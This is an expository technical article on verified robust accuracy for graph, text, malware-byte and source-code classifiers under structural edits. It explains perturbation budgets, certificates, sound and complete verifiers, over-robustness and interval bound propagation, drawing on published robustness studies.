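# Verified robust accuracy for classifiers whose inputs can be structurally edited

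## What does verified robust accuracy measure?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its verified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and for which there is a proof that the label stays correct under every change from a stated set. Researchers developed this measure in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Ordinary test accuracy does not measure how well a classifier handles such inputs. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes detectors of malicious PDF files that reach 99 percent accuracy but fail after someone adds invisible metadata or makes the document longer.

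Much of the research on such proofs concerns images, where altering an input means changing pixel values slightly. Graphs, sentences and files need different treatment because people alter them by adding, removing or replacing whole pieces.

### Graphs, text and files

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Some classifiers label one node of a large graph, and others label a whole small graph. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) shows a failure of each kind of classifier. In a fraud-detection graph of Amazon data, adding one edge made the classifier label a fraudulent node as non-fraudulent. In MUTAG, a collection of 188 molecules stored as graphs, adding or deleting one edge made a classifier wrongly report a chemical property, although the edited graph no longer described a valid molecule.

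*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) gives an example for text. A sentiment classifier labelled the film review line "you've seen them a million times" negative, but labelled it positive when "seen" was changed to "sern". With up to three typos allowed, each replacing a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard, the line has 2,951 variants. Checking all of them found the damaging one, which HotFlip, a standard automated attack on text classifiers, had missed.

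Files can be edited much like text, with bytes in place of letters. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that read a program as a sequence of bytes and label it benign or malicious. An attacker can insert, delete or overwrite bytes. A few edits may be enough to evade detection. When the researchers ran a set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of programs, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule in 83 percent of the matches.

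All of these are structural edits. An edge is either present or absent, with nothing in between. Adding −0.09 to a byte does not give a byte, and inserting one byte shifts everything after it, so subtracting the old file from the new one is not meaningful. Evaluations therefore usually measure an attacker's effort by counting edits, and the budget is the largest count they allow. The perturbation set $B(x)$ of an input $x$ contains every version of $x$ within the budget, including $x$ itself.

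In graphs an edit can also act at a distance. Most graph classifiers are message-passing graph neural networks (GNNs), which compute a vector for each node, layer by layer. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, layer $k$ computes

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(W_1^{(k)}\, h_v^{(k-1)} + W_2^{(k)}\, \mathrm{aggr}\{\,h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\,\} + b^{(k)}\Big).$$

The new vector of node $v$ combines its own previous vector with the sum, maximum or mean of the previous vectors of its neighbours $N(v)$, using trained weights $W$ and offsets $b$. Except in the last layer, $\sigma$ then replaces negative entries with zero. The starting vector $h_v^{(0)}$ holds the node's attributes. The final vector has one entry for each class, and the node's label is the class with the largest entry. To label a whole graph, the network first pools the vectors of all the nodes, for instance by adding them. Deleting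 an edge removes one term from the aggregate at one node. The next layer passes the difference on to that node's neighbours, and after $K$ layers the label of a node depends on everything within $K$ steps of it.

### The definition and its two bounds

Suppose the test set consists of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its correct label, and write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to $x$. True robust accuracy is

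$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x') = y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \in B(x_i) \,\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The words "for every" make this a harsh measure. If a classifier handles 2,950 variants of the film-review line correctly and gets one wrong, the line contributes zero. Accuracy averaged over random typos would be close to 1 for the same line, and would say little about someone who looks for the bad typo on purpose.

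Computing the sum directly means trying every member of every perturbation set, and the sets grow fast. For the film-review sentences, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues counted at most 206 variants of a sentence after one typo, 21,116 after two and 1,436,026 after three. Huang, Marchant and colleagues estimated that checking 128 byte edits to a program by brute force would take more than $10^{308}$ runs of the classifier. True robust accuracy is therefore usually unknown, so researchers bound it from above and below.

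An attack searches through some members of the perturbation set $B(x)$ and stops when the classifier gets one wrong. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs for which the classifier is right on the original and on everything the attack tried, and it is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A verifier takes the classifier, the input, the correct label and the perturbation set, and either produces a certificate, which is a proof that $f(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in the set, or fails to. Verified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs with a certificate, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

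The order of the scores follows input by input. If a verifier that makes no false claims certifies an input, then the classifier is right on the whole perturbation set. In that case it is also right on the part of the set that the attack tried, and if it is right on that part, it is right on the original, which always counts among the versions tried. An input that scores 1 on one measure thus scores 1 on every measure further along the chain, and averaging over the test set gives

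$$\text{verified} \;\le\; \text{true} \;\le\; \text{under attack} \;\le\; \text{clean}.$$

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports verified robust accuracy as a lower bound on true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack as an upper bound. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, treat the two as the ends of an interval that better verifiers and better attacks can narrow.

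The chain holds only if all four scores use the same test inputs and the attack stays inside the perturbation set. Chen and colleagues trained a PDF classifier with a verified score of 99.68 percent against deletions within any one branch of a file's internal tree. An attacker who could insert and delete anywhere reduced the same model's accuracy to 7.38 percent. The two figures are consistent because the second attack used edits outside the set that the certificates cover.

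Verified robust accuracy measured on a test set is also only an estimate of its value on the population the inputs come from. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) proves that expected accuracy on that population cannot fall below the population value, however an adversary alters the inputs within the allowed distance. The paper relates the measured score to the population value with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average over independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. With at least 95 percent confidence, the measured score is within 4.3 percentage points of the population value for 1,000 independent test inputs, and within 43 points for ten.

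### Soundness and completeness

The left end of the chain depends on the verifier being sound, meaning it never calls an input robust when it is not. A sound verifier can still fail to certify a robust input. As Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, a certificate may be missing either because the input is not robust or because the method is too loose to prove that it is. A verifier is complete, or exact, if it is sound and, given enough time, always determines which explanation applies.

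If a complete verifier finishes on every test input, the verified score equals true robust accuracy. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports this result for two image networks, with a certificate or an adversarial example for every test sample at every size of change tested. On other networks, the solver ran out of time on some samples, which left a gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. Li and colleagues note that an attack that always found an adversarial example wherever one exists would also give true robust accuracy, because its failure on an input would prove that none exists. Ordinary attacks can miss adversarial examples, so their failures don't prove this.

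With an incomplete verifier, the score depends on the verifier as well as the classifier. Maleki and Adibi report results for one handwritten-digit network under small numerical changes to the image. A fast, loose verifier certified 14 percent of the inputs. A slower one with tighter bounds certified only 22 percent, partly because its computation failed to converge on some inputs. Running the fast verifier first and the slow one on the remaining inputs certified 36 percent, and the upper bound on robust accuracy was 48 percent. A high score from a sound verifier is strong evidence that a classifier is robust to the edits in question, but a low score may reflect the verifier's limits, so it is only weak evidence that the classifier is fragile.

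Some methods give certificates that hold only with high probability, because they estimate the classifier's behaviour from random samples. Under the definition Li and colleagues use, such a method may wrongly certify a non-robust input with probability at most $\alpha$, commonly 0.1 percent. At that rate, we would expect at most one false certificate among 1,000 non-robust inputs. The left-hand inequality in the chain then holds with high confidence rather than certainty, though a small $\alpha$ hardly affects the score.

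### What counts as a success

An input counts toward verified robust accuracy only if the classifier labels the original correctly and a certificate covers its whole perturbation set. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) states both conditions in its definition. In its results for images of clothing, 89.1 percent of the test images got the correct label, and 79.54 percent also got a certificate.

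Everything else counts as a failure, including cases the verifier leaves undecided, most often because it runs out of time. Liu and colleagues gave their verifier 300 seconds for each task. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, allowed two hours for each graph and recorded the result as robust, non-robust or time-out. In their study, the choice of solver also changed the count. They classed 3,549 verification problems on ENZYMES, a collection of 600 protein graphs, as robust. The weakest of their five solver set-ups proved 3,444 of these within the limit, and the strongest proved 3,548.

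An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown", and a method based on random sampling may abstain. The method that Huang, Marchant and colleagues built gives no label when its samples do not favour one class clearly enough. If abstentions count as failures, verified robust accuracy can be lower than clean accuracy even with a budget of zero edits.

These rules keep the score a lower bound, and a small example shows what goes wrong without them. Suppose a classifier correctly labels nine of ten test graphs, and an attack breaks two of the nine. A verifier run on the nine proves five robust, refutes three by producing a damaging edit for each, and times out on one. The two graphs that the attack broke are among the three refuted.

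| Graphs | Original label | Attack | Verifier | Robust in truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | correct | finds nothing | proof | yes |
| 6 and 7 | correct | breaks both | refutation | no |
| 8 | correct | finds nothing | refutation | no |
| 9 | correct | finds nothing | time-out | unknown |
| 10 | wrong | not run | not run | no |

Clean accuracy is 0.9, because nine originals have the correct label. Accuracy under attack is 0.7, because seven of those nine survive the attack. The verified score is 0.5. True robust accuracy is 0.5 or 0.6, depending on whether graph 9 is robust. The attack alone gave an upper bound of 0.7, but the verifier lowered it to 0.6 by finding a damaging edit for graph 8 that the attack had missed. Refutations like this are worth reporting because they lower the upper bound, even though they add nothing to the verified score.

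Dropping the time-out gives five proofs out of nine graphs, or 0.56, which is too high if graph 9 is not robust. Dropping the misclassified graph as well gives five out of eight, or 0.63, which is above the true robust accuracy whether or not graph 9 is robust. Such numbers may still be useful for comparing verifiers, but they no longer bound the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Stable predictions, certified radii and curves

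Many verifiers, especially those for graphs, check whether the predicted label can change, regardless of whether it is correct. Liu and colleagues define robustness this way, as do Hojny and colleagues. Counting these verifiers' "robust" verdicts gives the share of predictions proven stable. If the verifier in the example also proved that the wrong label of graph 10 never changes, that share would be 0.6, while the verified score would still be 0.5. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every file benign has only stable predictions, because no edit changes its output, but it detects no malware.

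When a paper reports only the stable share $s$ and the clean accuracy $c$ on the same inputs, the verified score is between $\max(0, s + c - 1)$ and $\min(s, c)$. For example, if $s = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$, the score is between 0.5 and 0.6. This conversion requires the verifier to rule out every other class for each input counted as stable. Hojny and colleagues tested each prediction against only one other class, which is enough for the two classes of MUTAG but leaves four of the five other classes in ENZYMES untested.

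A verified score can also mislead when the test set contains only one class. Chen and colleagues computed theirs on 3,416 malicious PDFs, since their aim was to stop malware from passing as benign. A classifier that called every file malicious would get a perfect verified score on that set, so they also report the false positive rate. Their main model averaged 92.27 percent verified robust accuracy over three kinds of edit and wrongly flagged 0.56 percent of benign files.

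The average or median certified radius is a related measure. An input's certified radius is the largest budget for which a method issues a certificate, while the verified score measures how many correct inputs have certificates at one chosen budget. Suppose one classifier has certificates up to two edits for all ten of its test inputs, and another has a certificate up to twenty edits for one of the ten and none for the rest. Both have an average radius of 2. Their verified scores are 1.0 and 0.1 at a budget of two edits, and 0 and 0.1 at three. Radius and clean accuracy can also move in opposite directions. The method of Huang, Marchant and colleagues classifies many copies of a file after deleting bytes at random. Raising the deletion rate from 99.5 to 99.9 percent increased the median certified radius from 137 to 688 bytes but reduced clean accuracy from 96.5 to 83.7 percent.

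For methods that return a certified radius for each input, researchers usually plot verified robust accuracy against the edit budget. The height of the curve at $r$ is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least $r$. The curve never rises, and its drop from one budget to a larger one is the share of correctly labeled inputs whose certified radius is at least the first budget but less than the second. If misclassified inputs count as having radius zero and edits come in whole numbers, the heights at 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to the average certified radius, but different curves can have the same average.

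A single point on the curve can mislead, because the score can drop sharply just beyond it. Huang, Marchant and colleagues report a verified score of 91 percent at a budget of 128 bytes on their malware test set. At the 99.5 percent deletion rate, the median radius is 137 bytes, so at least half of the files have no certificate at 138. The score therefore stays above 90 percent up to 128 bytes and then falls by more than 40 points over the next ten. Where the curve falls also differs between training methods. In *CEAR* (2026), a study of image classifiers under numerical noise, one model scores near zero beyond a radius of 2.0, while a related model trained with noise of varying strength keeps about 25 percent. If two curves cross, the better classifier depends on the budget that matters to the user.

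### Where the metric came from

Verified robust accuracy was first used for images. *MixTrain* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defined it as the percentage of test samples that a sound analysis can show to have no violation, and called it a lower bound on robust accuracy. The paper paired it with "estimated robust accuracy", which is measured with known attacks. In April 2019, Chen and colleagues, including several members of the same group, applied both terms to structural edits of PDF files, which insert or delete branches of the file's internal tree.

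Later in 2019, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues applied verified accuracy to text, allowing character substitutions and the replacement of words with synonyms. They described their paper as the first on verifying neural networks for language. They reported accuracy on the original inputs, under attack, by a fast verifier and by exhaustive checking, so for small edit budgets readers could compare the true robust accuracy with the upper bound from the attack and the lower bound from the verifier. Accuracy under attack was sometimes far above the true value. One model trained against attacks scored 74.9 percent under attack and 25.8 percent under exhaustive checking.

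Certificates for graph classifiers also date from 2019, when *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) gave the first, for changes to node attributes. It left changes to edges for later work, and Bojchevski and Günnemann covered those the same year. According to Hojny and colleagues' review of earlier work, in 2020 Jin and colleagues published further certificates for edits to graph structure, and Zügner and Günnemann published one for the removal of edges.

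"Certified accuracy" and "verified accuracy" usually mean verified robust accuracy, but "empirical robust accuracy" has two conflicting meanings. In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, it means accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Maleki and Adibi use it for the verified score, which is a lower bound.

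## Which edits are allowed, and how does the choice change the score?

A certificate covers only the inputs in the perturbation set $B(x)$, so the choice of allowed edits determines what a verified score means. Two reasonable choices can give very different scores for the same classifier and data. Some verification research also uses "structural" for coordinated changes to continuous inputs such as images and audio, where many numbers change together but no piece is added or removed.

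### Budgets for graphs

Liu and colleagues define the set for a directed graph with nodes $V$ and edges $E$. They begin with a set $F$ of fragile edges, which are the pairs of nodes where an attacker can add a missing edge or delete an existing one. An edited graph with edges $\tilde E$ belongs to the perturbation set if

$$E \setminus F \;\subseteq\; \tilde E \;\subseteq\; E \cup F,$$

$$|E \setminus \tilde E| + |\tilde E \setminus E| \;\le\; \Delta,$$

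$$|N(v) \setminus \tilde N(v)| + |\tilde N(v) \setminus N(v)| \;\le\; \delta_v \quad \text{for every node } v.$$

Here $N(v)$ contains the nodes with an edge into $v$ before the edits, and $\tilde N(v)$ contains those with an edge into $v$ afterwards. The top line keeps every pair outside $F$ unchanged. The middle line is the global budget, which allows at most $\Delta$ deletions and additions in total. The bottom line is the local budget, which allows at most $\delta_v$ changes to edges pointing into $v$. Because the definition counts directed edges, removing an undirected edge that a data set stores as two directed ones uses two units of budget.

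Local budgets matter most in large graphs. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, give the example of Cora, a citation network with 5,278 edges in their version. A global budget of 5 percent allows 263 edits, and without local budgets an attacker could use all of them on one node.

The choice of $F$ matters just as much. Setting $F = E$ allows only deletions, while putting every pair of nodes in $F$ allows any edge to be added or deleted. Liu and colleagues found that a large $F$ slows their verifier down a lot, so they tested edge addition with just one randomly chosen missing incoming edge per node, or three in the data sets of small graphs. A node in their version of Cora could receive an edge from any of 2,707 others, so a certificate from this test leaves nearly all possible additions unchecked. Any damaging additions the test finds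 are still damaging when all additions are allowed.

Small graphs already have too many edited versions to check one by one. An undirected graph with 18 nodes, about the average for the molecules in MUTAG, has 153 possible edges. Flipping an edge means deleting it if it is there and adding it if it is not. The number of graphs within two flips is

$$1 + 153 + \binom{153}{2} = 11{,}782,$$

and within five flips it is about 677 million. If the graph has 20 edges and the evaluation allows only deletions, five edits give just 21,700 graphs. If edges have directions, there are 306 possible edges, and five flips give about 22 billion graphs. All three evaluations could report a score "at a budget of five".

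### Budgets for text and files

For sequences, the simplest measure is Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. It works for replacements but handles insertions and deletions badly. For example, two edits turn "stable" into "tables" (deleting the first "s" and adding one at the end), but the words differ at all six positions.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues therefore use edit distance. They choose a set $O$ of operations from deleting, inserting and substituting a single element, and define $\mathrm{dist}_O(x, x')$ as the smallest number of these operations that turns $x$ into $x'$. The perturbation set for budget $r$ is then

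$$B_r(x) = \{\, x' : \mathrm{dist}_O(x, x') \le r \,\}.$$

If the set of allowed operations $O$ contains insertion, deletion and replacement, the edit distance is the Levenshtein distance. Any sequence within Hamming distance $r$ of the original is also within Levenshtein distance $r$, so a Levenshtein certificate of radius $r$ covers up to $r$ replacements. If $O$ contains only insertion and deletion, each replacement takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion.

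Huang, Marchant and colleagues also group the bytes of a program into machine instructions and count edits to whole instructions, since malware authors tend to edit at that level. A budget of ten then allows edits to ten instructions. They argue that the number of edits reflects the attacker's effort, because many attacks on malware detectors repeat small local changes, so the distance from the original file grows roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions.

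The effort an edit takes is a poor guide to whether it should be allowed in text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Evaluations of text classifiers therefore often restrict replacements to a list of synonyms for each word and limit how many words may change. If 20 words in a sentence have five synonyms each, replacing up to two of them gives 4,851 versions, including the original.

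Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, let the evaluator write such restrictions as rules. Each rule $T$ has a pattern that picks out the pieces of text it applies to, and a function that lists the allowed replacements for such a piece. A specification

$$S = \{(T_1, \delta_1), \dots, (T_n, \delta_n)\}$$

allows rule $T_i$ up to $\delta_i$ times. For instance, one rule may replace "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and another may swap two neighbouring vowels. Allowing each rule once turns "This house is nice" into six sentences, including the original and "This huose is pleasant". The rules may not touch overlapping pieces of text, so "plaesant", a synonym with a typo in it, is outside the set. A certificate for this specification would not cover it.

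Rules make the sets more realistic, but the sets can still be huge. Zhang and colleagues counted 20,252,321,116 versions of a 300-character string after up to four deletions and one substitution of a neighbouring key. To check every version in their tests on news articles, they had to confine the typos to the first 30 or 35 characters of each article.

### Larger sets, lower scores

If one perturbation set contains another, a classifier that is right on every member of the larger set is also right on every member of the smaller one. Allowing more edits can therefore lower true robust accuracy but never raise it. The same holds for verified scores if the evaluator reuses certificates, because a proof for the larger set also covers the smaller one.

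Zhang and colleagues measured how the choice of edits changes the score of a normally trained sentiment classifier with 82.4 percent clean accuracy. They tried every allowed version of each sentence, so their figures are true robust accuracy. The classifier scored 64.4 percent when they allowed up to two synonym replacements and two deletions of minor words such as "the". Replacing the deletions with up to two duplicated words lowered the score to 47.9 percent, and allowing all three kinds of edit lowered it to 42.4 percent. The last figure had to be the lowest because that set of edits contains both of the others. Neither of the first two sets contains the other, so the lower score with duplications shows that this classifier is less robust to them than to deletions.

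Liu and colleagues ran their verifier on graph networks that add up the vectors of a node's neighbours, and counted how many predictions it proved stable as they allowed more deletions.

| Global budget | Cora, stable (of 2,708 nodes) | MUTAG, stable (of 188 graphs) | ENZYMES, stable (of 600 graphs) | ENZYMES, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,544 | 6 | 582 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,404 | 6 | 399 | 105 |
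| 5 | 2,259 | 4 | 43 | 448 |
| 10 | 2,251 | 0 | 9 | 390 |
| 50 | 2,251 | 0 | 2 | 56 |

The counts include wrong predictions that stay the same. For Cora and ENZYMES, they also consider only one rival class, so they are not verified scores. They still show how much the budget matters. On MUTAG, a single deletion could change the prediction for 182 of the 188 molecules. On Cora, most predictions stayed the same at every budget in the table.

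A larger edit budget gives an attacker more options and also makes the verifier's task harder, and the ENZYMES figures mix these two effects. At a budget of five, the verifier ran out of time on 448 graphs, so the number of stable predictions could be anywhere from 43 to 491. At a budget of 50, it left fewer graphs undecided because it had found damaging deletions for 542.

Even the ranking of two methods can depend on which edits are allowed. Zhang and colleagues compared training on damaging examples found by the HotFlip attack with their own method, A3T, which combines such examples with computed bounds. They trained each classifier against the kinds of typo they later tested. With one deletion and one wrong key allowed, HotFlip training gave 38.0 percent robust accuracy and the HotFlip version of A3T gave 32.9 percent. With one insertion in place of the deletion, HotFlip training gave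 33.4 percent and A3T gave 44.7 percent.

### Edits that break the input or change its label

Requiring a classifier to give every edited version of an input the same label is reasonable only if the edits don't change the correct label, and limiting the number of edits doesn't guarantee this.

Some edits produce inputs that make no sense, such as invalid molecules in MUTAG. With one edit allowed on that dataset, Liu and colleagues found a false positive rate of 12.7 percent for networks that average over neighbours. If a chemistry program rejects impossible molecules before they reach the classifier, a score that counts failures on them is too pessimistic. Choosing $F$ carefully can exclude some of these cases, but $F$ lists edges one at a time, so a rule that one bond may disappear only if another forms at the same atom needs a more detailed definition. Synonym lists can similarly produce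 ungrammatical text. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, synonym swaps turn "a dream cast" into "a dreaming casting", and the classifier's label for the film review changes from positive to negative.

An edit causes a more serious problem when it leaves the input valid but changes its correct label. Gosch and colleagues argue that this happens often in graphs. People can see that an altered image still shows the same thing, but they cannot easily check this for a large graph. Most nodes in real graphs also have few edges, so a budget of two or three edits may be enough to replace a node's whole neighbourhood.

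They make the argument precise by comparing the classifier $f$ with a reference classifier $g$, whose output is treated as the correct answer. Suppose the two agree on the original graph $x$. An edited graph $x'$ is adversarial if $g(x') = g(x)$ but $f(x') \ne g(x)$, meaning that the correct answer stayed the same but the classifier's answer changed. It is an over-robust example if $g(x') \ne g(x)$ but $f(x') = g(x)$, meaning that the correct answer changed but the classifier's answer did not. The usual definition of robustness counts over-robust examples as successes.

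Real data rarely come with such a reference, so Gosch and colleagues generated their own graphs. They assigned each of 1,000 nodes to one of two classes at random, then joined each pair of nodes with probability 0.63 percent if they shared a class and 0.15 percent if they didn't. This gives roughly the edge counts of Cora. They drew each node's attributes from a normal distribution centered on its class average. Because they knew how the graphs were generated, they could compute the most likely class of a new node from its attributes, its edges and the labels of the other nodes. No classifier can be more accurate on average than this calculation, called the Bayes classifier, and they used it as $g$.

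They then connected new nodes to members of the opposite class and checked whether the most likely class changed. How often it changed depended on how much the attributes reveal about the class. In one setting, attributes alone allow 68.4 percent accuracy, and attributes with edges allow 91.7 percent. In that setting, one added edge changed the most likely class for 9.1 percent of nodes, two for 25.7 percent and three for 46.8 percent. When the budget was two more than the node's number of edges, the class changed for 99.4 percent. These are lower bounds, since the test tried only one pattern of edits. When the attributes nearly determined the class by themselves, three added edges changed it for only 1.7 percent of nodes.

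In the first setting, with three edits allowed, the Bayes classifier changes its answer for at least 46.8 percent of nodes, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 53.2 percent. Edge edits do not affect a classifier that uses only the attributes, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy of 68.4 percent. It therefore scores higher on the usual measure than the Bayes classifier, which makes the best possible use of the edges.

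Trained networks show the same tendency. Gosch and colleagues measured how many edits a network withstood relative to the node's number of edges, then computed the share of this robustness that came after the right answer had changed. Under a deliberately weak attack, in a setting where attributes revealed little, the share was 30.3 percent for a graph convolutional network, a common type of GNN. Combining the network with label propagation, which spreads the known labels of training nodes along the edges, reduced the share to 20.9 percent without lowering test accuracy. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, the share for the plain network was 11.4 percent. Under strong attacks, the networks also ranked in the same order whether or not the measure accounted for changed labels, so the problem may affect comparisons between networks less than the scores themselves.

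They also prove that robustness in their sense need not reduce accuracy when classifying a newly added node. The Bayes classifier makes no adversarial or over-robust errors relative to itself, and its ordinary error is the lowest possible, so it minimises any weighted sum of the three errors. Any other classifier that reaches the same minimum must have the same ordinary error.

It is unclear how far this carries over to real graphs. On Cora-ML, a related citation network, the typical node with one edge withstood more than ten added edges before the classifier changed its answer. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness there, but they have no reference classifier to confirm it. The same edit to the same graph can also call for different responses, depending on what it represents. A fraudster who adds links to honest users is still a fraudster, even if the links make honesty look more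 likely, so the classifier should keep its answer. Gosch and colleagues describe a different case, in which an attacker takes over an honest account and tries to stay undetected. The new links are then evidence of a real change, and the classifier should respond to them. An evaluator therefore has to know how the new edges come about before deciding whether to include the edit.

### Edit costs and relabelled graphs

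The correct label after an edit is usually unknown, but renumbering a graph's nodes certainly preserves it, because the numbering is arbitrary. A computer stores the edges as a table $A$ of zeros and ones, with a row and a column for each node. Renumbering can change many entries in this table, so counting changed entries can give a large edit size even though the graph is the same.

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, propose comparing two graphs only after finding the numbering that makes them most alike:

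$$d(A, A') = \min_{P} \, \lVert A - P A' P^{\top} \rVert_0 ,$$

where $P$ ranges over all ways to renumber the nodes and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. This is the graph edit distance. The matching perturbation set contains every graph within the ordinary budget and every renumbered copy of it. Deciding whether two graphs lie within a given edit distance is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases, so working with this set looks hopeless at first.

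For most graph neural networks, a certificate that the prediction is right for an edited graph $x'$ also covers every renumbered copy of $x'$, with no extra work. These networks take sums, averages or maximums over neighbours, which do not depend on the order of the nodes. Renumbering the input therefore only renumbers the predicted labels in the same way, a property called equivariance. Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that an ordinary certificate for such a network already holds for graph edit distance. Using that distance makes the perturbation set much larger without changing the verified score.

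Their other proposal gives each kind of edit its own cost. If inserting an edge costs $c_+$ and deleting one costs $c_-$, the perturbation set contains the graphs for which

$$c_+ \cdot (\text{edges inserted}) + c_- \cdot (\text{edges deleted}) \;\le\; \epsilon .$$

If inserting an edge costs $c_+ = 4$ and deleting one costs $c_- = 1$, an attacker with a budget of 4 can insert one edge or delete four. An infinite cost forbids an edit. Earlier deterministic certificates for graphs handled only costs of one or infinity, and Schuchardt and colleagues extended them to arbitrary costs.

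In their tests on Cora-ML with a randomly smoothed classifier, raising the cost of insertions increased the verified score considerably at the same budget, while raising the cost of deletions had almost no effect. They take this as a sign that insertions are much more effective at changing predictions, which agrees with earlier attack experiments. Part of the difference may come from the smoothing method, which deleted each existing edge with probability 0.8 and added each missing one with probability 0.001. The classifier votes over copies that are already missing most of their edges, so a few more deletions probably have little effect. However, the cost of insertions also mattered more when a deterministic method was tested on changes to node attributes.

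Raising the cost of an edit shrinks the perturbation set, so it can never lower true robust accuracy, and a higher score after such a change is not new evidence about the classifier. Costs are useful when they come from the application, for example if a spammer can delete old links freely but has to persuade other users to create new ones. They do not solve the problem that Gosch and colleagues raise, because the same low-cost edit may change the right answer for a node with two edges but not for one with two hundred.

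### Edits to program code

Source code has an advantage over graphs and sentences because many edits provably leave a program's behaviour unchanged. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) tested eight such edits on networks that predict a function's name from its code. Before any edits, one network, code2seq, had an F1 score of 41.4, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that are predicted. An attack that chose the most damaging version of each edit lowered the score by 10.2 points by adding a print statement, 7.8 by adding a try-catch block (code that handles errors) and 4.7 by renaming a parameter. Adding dead code, which never affects the result, lowered it by 2.9 points, renaming local variables by 2.5 and renaming fields by 2.0. Rewriting true-or-false constants or unrolling a loop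 lowered it by at most half a point. These results give only upper bounds on robustness, and the paper offers no certificates.

Han, Song and colleagues (2026) have since presented a certificate for renaming, in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code*, and they describe it as the first certificate for code models. Their method makes 100 copies of a program, alters the characters in 90 percent of its identifiers (the names that programmers choose for variables and functions) and takes a majority vote. For defect detection, they report an average certified radius of 1.63 renamed identifiers, out of an average of 6.55 per program.

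The proof by Han and colleagues relies on the original and attacked programs giving identical copies once the method hides every name the attacker changed. This holds if hiding a name means blanking it out, but their experiments change only some of its characters, so a name and its replacement usually still differ afterwards. The reported radii are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees. They also tested CODA, an attack that changes the structure of the code. The vote reduced its success rate from 44.4 to 11.7 percent, but their certificate does not cover such changes.

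A different approach builds the guarantee into the network, much as GNNs ignore node numbering. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for the order of statements. Swapping `x=2` and `y=4` doesn't change what a program does, because neither statement uses the other's result. The paper's network, SymC, receives a graph of which statements depend on which, and gives the same answer for every reordering that preserves this graph. Such reorderings changed GPT-4's answer in 43 percent of cases, CodeLlama's in 18 percent and a graph network's in 7 percent. SymC's rate is zero by construction, so its verified robust accuracy on this perturbation set equals its clean accuracy, however many reorderings are applied.

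Neither guarantee covers print statements, dead code, unrolled loops or try-catch blocks. An edit-distance certificate would cover a short print statement, because it covers every insertion within its budget. But it would count renaming a variable that appears thirty times as thirty edits, although a programmer would consider it one.

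## How can bounds prove a prediction without trying every edit?

Because a classifier picks the class with the highest score, proving that no allowed edit changes the correct label $y$ only requires studying the gap between the score of $y$ and the score of each rival class $c$. The worst-case margin is the smallest value of this gap over the perturbation set:

$$m_c(x) = \min_{x' \in B(x)} \big( s_y(x') - s_c(x') \big),$$

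where $s_k(x')$ is the score of class $k$ on the edited input $x'$. If $m_c(x)$ is positive for every rival $c$, the classifier is right on the whole perturbation set.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets an attacker replace every word of a film review with a similar word. The median review then has $10^{31}$ versions, too many to search for this minimum.

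A lower bound on each margin can prove a prediction robust without a search through every edit. Suppose a fast calculation gives a number $L_c$ that is guaranteed not to exceed the margin $m_c(x)$. If $L_c$ is positive for every rival $c$, all the margins are positive too, and the calculation is a certificate. A negative $L_c$ is inconclusive, because the true margin may still be positive. Proving that an input is not robust requires finding an edit with a negative gap.

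### Intervals for text

The simplest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation. Two groups, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues, applied it to text in 2019. A text classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, its word vector. The method finds a range that contains the vectors of all allowed replacements for a word, calculates the resulting range of every later number in the network, and compares the ranges of the final scores.

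Jia and colleagues build the starting ranges one coordinate at a time. If $S(x,i)$ contains the words allowed at position $i$ and $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the vector for word $w$, the range is

$$\Big[\min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j,\ \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j\Big].$$

Together these ranges form a box that contains every allowed sentence, along with many points that match no sentence at all.

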